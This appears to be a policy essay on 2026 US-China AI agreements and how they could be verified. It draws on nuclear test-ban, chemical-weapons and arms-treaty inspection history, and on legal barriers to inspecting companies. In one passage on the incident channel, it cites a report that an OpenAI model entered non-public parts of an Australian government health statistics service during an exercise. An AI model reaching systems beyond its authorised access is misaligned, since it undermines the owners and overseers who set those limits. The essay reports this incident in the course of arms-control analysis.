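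During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to a continuing dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Both governments confirmed this in written statements, though China's was a single page with few details (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House fact sheet on the visit does not define an incident.

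Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary did not list that subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, neither government had announced a date for the November round of the dialogue or said who would staff the channel.

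Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions" in the same sentence, and these are very different commitments. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. In that account, only Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump warned at the meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

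Neither side has explained how the military pledge will work, as Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate November exchange. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether anyone could check these commitments

| Commitment | What the other side could check | What it still would not know |
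|---|---|---|
| Hold a dialogue on AI | Whether officials met, and which agencies came | Whether either government changed anything at home |
| Run a channel for incidents | Whether someone answers a test message | Whether the other side reported every serious incident |
| Exchange testing practices (an American expectation) | Whether the documents arrived | Whether any developer follows them |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions (by the American account) | What published military rules require | Whether an officer made a decision or merely approved the machine's choice |

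State A's promise specifies the models it covers, the duty on developers and a deadline. No commitment in the table specifies all three, so a government could keep every one of them without requiring anything of its AI companies.

The incident channel would be the easiest to turn into a checkable promise. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The wording left room for argument, but officials could use it to decide whether an incident had to be reported. No comparable rule for the AI channel is public. EconoTimes reports, for example, that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an exercise in June 2026. Nobody outside the two governments can tell whether Washington would have to inform Beijing of a similar case. Christopher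 LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

If a channel carried no messages, the silence would be as hard to interpret as that of State A's second developer. The two governments could reduce this problem by sending a report every month, even when they have nothing to declare. A false report would then be a clear lie, which an insider or a later news story could expose. The governments would also need to answer each other, which states do not always do. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after the American military shot down a Chinese balloon.

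### What Chinese and Western researchers propose together

Researchers from the two sides have gone further than their governments. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings Chinese and Western scientists together, published Shih and colleagues' paper on US-China verification. The paper draws on past cooperation between countries and explores three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

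The three categories roughly fit the methods already described. Audits, interviews and reviews of a regulator are forms of oversight; digital fingerprints and repeated calculations provide proof; and chip registers, power meters and devices on network cables are infrastructure. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more research, testing, and engagement with public authorities and industry. With today's technology, oversight would have to come first, because auditors can already work inside companies while the most promising devices exist only as designs. Oversight also requires the most political trust, because it requires people to be present.

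Papers that Chinese and Western researchers agree on bind no one, but they can settle vocabulary that officials will need. In Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 American and Chinese participants worked through risk scenarios and compared what they meant by "loss of control", according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

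*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether joint work in each area would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner the opportunity to do harm. It concludes that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for rivals. That is encouraging for the Safe AI Forum's programme, because the two countries could develop a monitoring device together before either agreed to install it.

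### What the nuclear test ban teaches

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Foreign seismometers could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of doubtful events. The Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year. The United States had asked for eight to ten and came down to seven. They never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside, and underground testing continued for decades.

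The negotiators argued about the number of inspections before settling what an inspection would involve, such as how large an area the team could search. The number alone also gave little indication of how well inspections would deter secret tests. Suppose inspectors choose at random among the year's ambiguous events, one of which is a secret test.

| Doubtful events in a year | Chance that three inspections include the secret test | Chance that seven do |
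|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 14% |
| 10 | 30% | 70% |

With 50 doubtful events, neither side's number of inspections would cover even the 17 percent that deterrence required in the easier example. With ten events, the Soviet number would exceed that threshold, and the American number would exceed the 67 percent required in the harder one. Better seismometers could therefore have helped more than a concession from either side, by reducing the number of doubtful events. In AI, better methods of detecting hidden training from power use could likewise reduce the number of intrusive visits a verifier has to demand.

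Early technical work can also go wrong. In 1958 experts from East and West jointly estimated how many monitoring stations a test ban would need. New American data soon showed that the estimate was too optimistic, and the Soviet side suspected the Americans of looking for a pretext to back out. A later group of seismologists, set up in Geneva in 1976, avoided some of these problems by working for years without a deadline. It had run two large international trials of its monitoring methods before governments began negotiating a comprehensive test ban in 1994.

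Joint experiments seem to have helped as well. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 a 1974 treaty between the two countries limiting the size of underground tests took effect. It is hard to say how much the experiments contributed, because Mikhail Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy on almost everything at the same time.

The most useful early work for AI would be agreeing on what to count. Without a treaty or access to a secret model, American and Chinese engineers could each run the same declared training job, compare their estimates of how many operations it used, and see where their methods give different results.

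### A middle power as verifier

If neither rival will admit the other's inspectors, both might accept inspectors from a third country. A state without a frontier developer has less use for stolen algorithms than the United States or China does, and it could use the same method to inspect both countries. In the 1980s six states, including Sweden, India and Mexico, offered to help monitor a halt to nuclear testing. Norway and Britain later worked on ways for a country without nuclear weapons to confirm that a nuclear-armed state had dismantled a warhead, without learning how the warhead worked.

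The United States and China have also tried neutral inspectors, with discouraging results. The Korean armistice of 1953 restricted the new weapons each side could bring in and set up a four-country commission to watch the ports of entry. The American-led command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The mixed teams often could not agree. The American side complained that the teams could not inspect the North properly, and it ended their work in the South in 1956.

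Choosing inspectors whom both sides accept would be better than letting each side choose its own. Few countries could supply them, because the inspectors would need AI expertise, good security and enough independence to publish a finding against a great power. A country that buys its chips from the United States and sells most of its exports to China might hesitate to offend either. A team from several middle powers would be harder to pressure, but more people would see sensitive material.

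### Foreign inspectors in private companies

Even a government that accepts inspectors may lack the power to send them into a company. The United States faced this problem with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and provides for international inspections of commercial chemical plants. The US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, so Congress included rules for warrants in the 1998 law that implements the convention.

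Under that law, the government first asks the company for its consent. If the company refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant, which requires showing that the inspection follows the convention's regular scheme. If the company refuses a challenge inspection, which takes place because another member state suspects a violation, the government needs a warrant based on probable cause, a higher standard. The law also bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis and lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security.

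A similar exemption for AI could cover nearly every frontier developer, since the armed forces may use the same models and data centres as ordinary customers. Probable cause would also be hard to show if the evidence came from a satellite image or a secret informant. A president could promise inspections in a joint statement with Xi, but that would not give anyone a legal right to enter OpenAI's offices. Congress would have to pass a law and could attach exemptions the president had not negotiated.

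China's data and secrecy laws create different barriers. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The counter-espionage law, broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security. The revised state secrets law of 2024 requires agencies to protect "work secrets", information that is not formally secret but could cause harm if leaked. Under these laws, an engineer in China could not be sure which of a foreign inspector's questions it was legal to answer.

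China can remove these obstacles more easily than the United States can, because the authorities that enforce the rules can also approve an exception. They did something similar for American inspectors of audit firms once Chinese companies risked losing their New York listings. But officials could also withdraw such approval quickly, so a treaty partner would want China to write inspectors' rights into its own law.

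### Whether verification or trust comes first

Some researchers want reliable checks in place before states rely on each other's restraint. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a halt to dangerous AI development, with verification as a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust each other. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* makes the same case for slowing automated AI research, and argues that with technical tools, neither country would have to trust the other naively.

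Others would begin with exchanges that need little verification. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited sharing of information about new threats and of methods for detecting dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to discover new pathogens. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder even that. The Center for American Progress hoped the September talks would gain time for research on controlling AI, and called for a joint statement by the two presidents.

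A third position is that neither rival will let inspectors in. American officials have come closest to saying so. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Kratsios did not mention inspectors, but an international body with access to American developers would presumably be unwelcome. The Chinese accounts of the September and November meetings do not mention inspection either. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests copying the nuclear and chemical agencies' practice of helping members with peaceful uses of the technology, but the two leading AI powers have little need of such help.

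Past agreements give some reason to doubt that refusal is permanent. Both countries accept inspections of their chemical industries. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored the gates of a private rocket-motor factory in Utah for 13 years, while Americans monitored a Soviet missile plant. The inspectors checked what left the factory but had no general right to move around inside it. A device that fingerprints the data leaving a data centre would apply the same idea to AI.

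The first two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern agreements of different depth. Governments can start exchanging accounts of their testing methods without inspectors, because each loses little if the other's account is poor. A government could lose a great deal if it stopped training large models while its rival secretly continued. Governments that start small may present meetings as progress and never fund the harder work. But if they wait for reliable verification, developers will train several more generations of models first. Joint research on verification would partly address both problems, but the governments have not announced any.

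### Who would declare a breach

Suppose a joint team found that two of State A's released models differed from the versions the independent body had tested. Someone would have to decide whether State A had broken its promise or one of its companies had broken the law. If the regulator had discovered the changes itself and fined the developer, the case would be evidence that State A's system worked. The government would be responsible for the breach if the regulator had known about the changes and done nothing.

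Under bilateral arms treaties, each side judges whether the other is complying. In 1983 American intelligence identified a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The two governments discussed it in a private commission, but the Soviet Union admitted the violation only in 1989. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty prohibited. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Developers would release many generations of AI models during a dispute that lasted five or six years.

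International bodies can reach a judgement without the accused state's agreement, but they struggle to punish a great power. The IAEA's board can find a state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons. A majority against the United States or China would be much harder to assemble. The FATF decides by consensus, excluding the state under review, but in an agreement between two countries this rule would leave the accuser as the only judge.

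The two governments could let a joint technical panel establish the facts and then each draw its own conclusion. The panel, with equal numbers from each side and a chair from a third country, could report whether the versions differed, when the developer made the change and what the regulator knew. Each government would find it harder to deny facts that its own experts had signed. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from an American think tank, includes consultation and review after an incident. The officials who carry these out could also examine suspected breaches.

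Responses could then escalate in agreed steps. State A might have 30 days to explain the two altered models, after which a joint team would repeat the tests. If State A refused, its partner could treat the refusal as a breach, suspend information sharing and, in a deeper agreement, resume work it had stopped. That last step would be a heavy penalty only if the partner had given up something valuable. Under the commitments of 2026, either country could respond to a breach by cancelling the talks, which would do the other very little harm.
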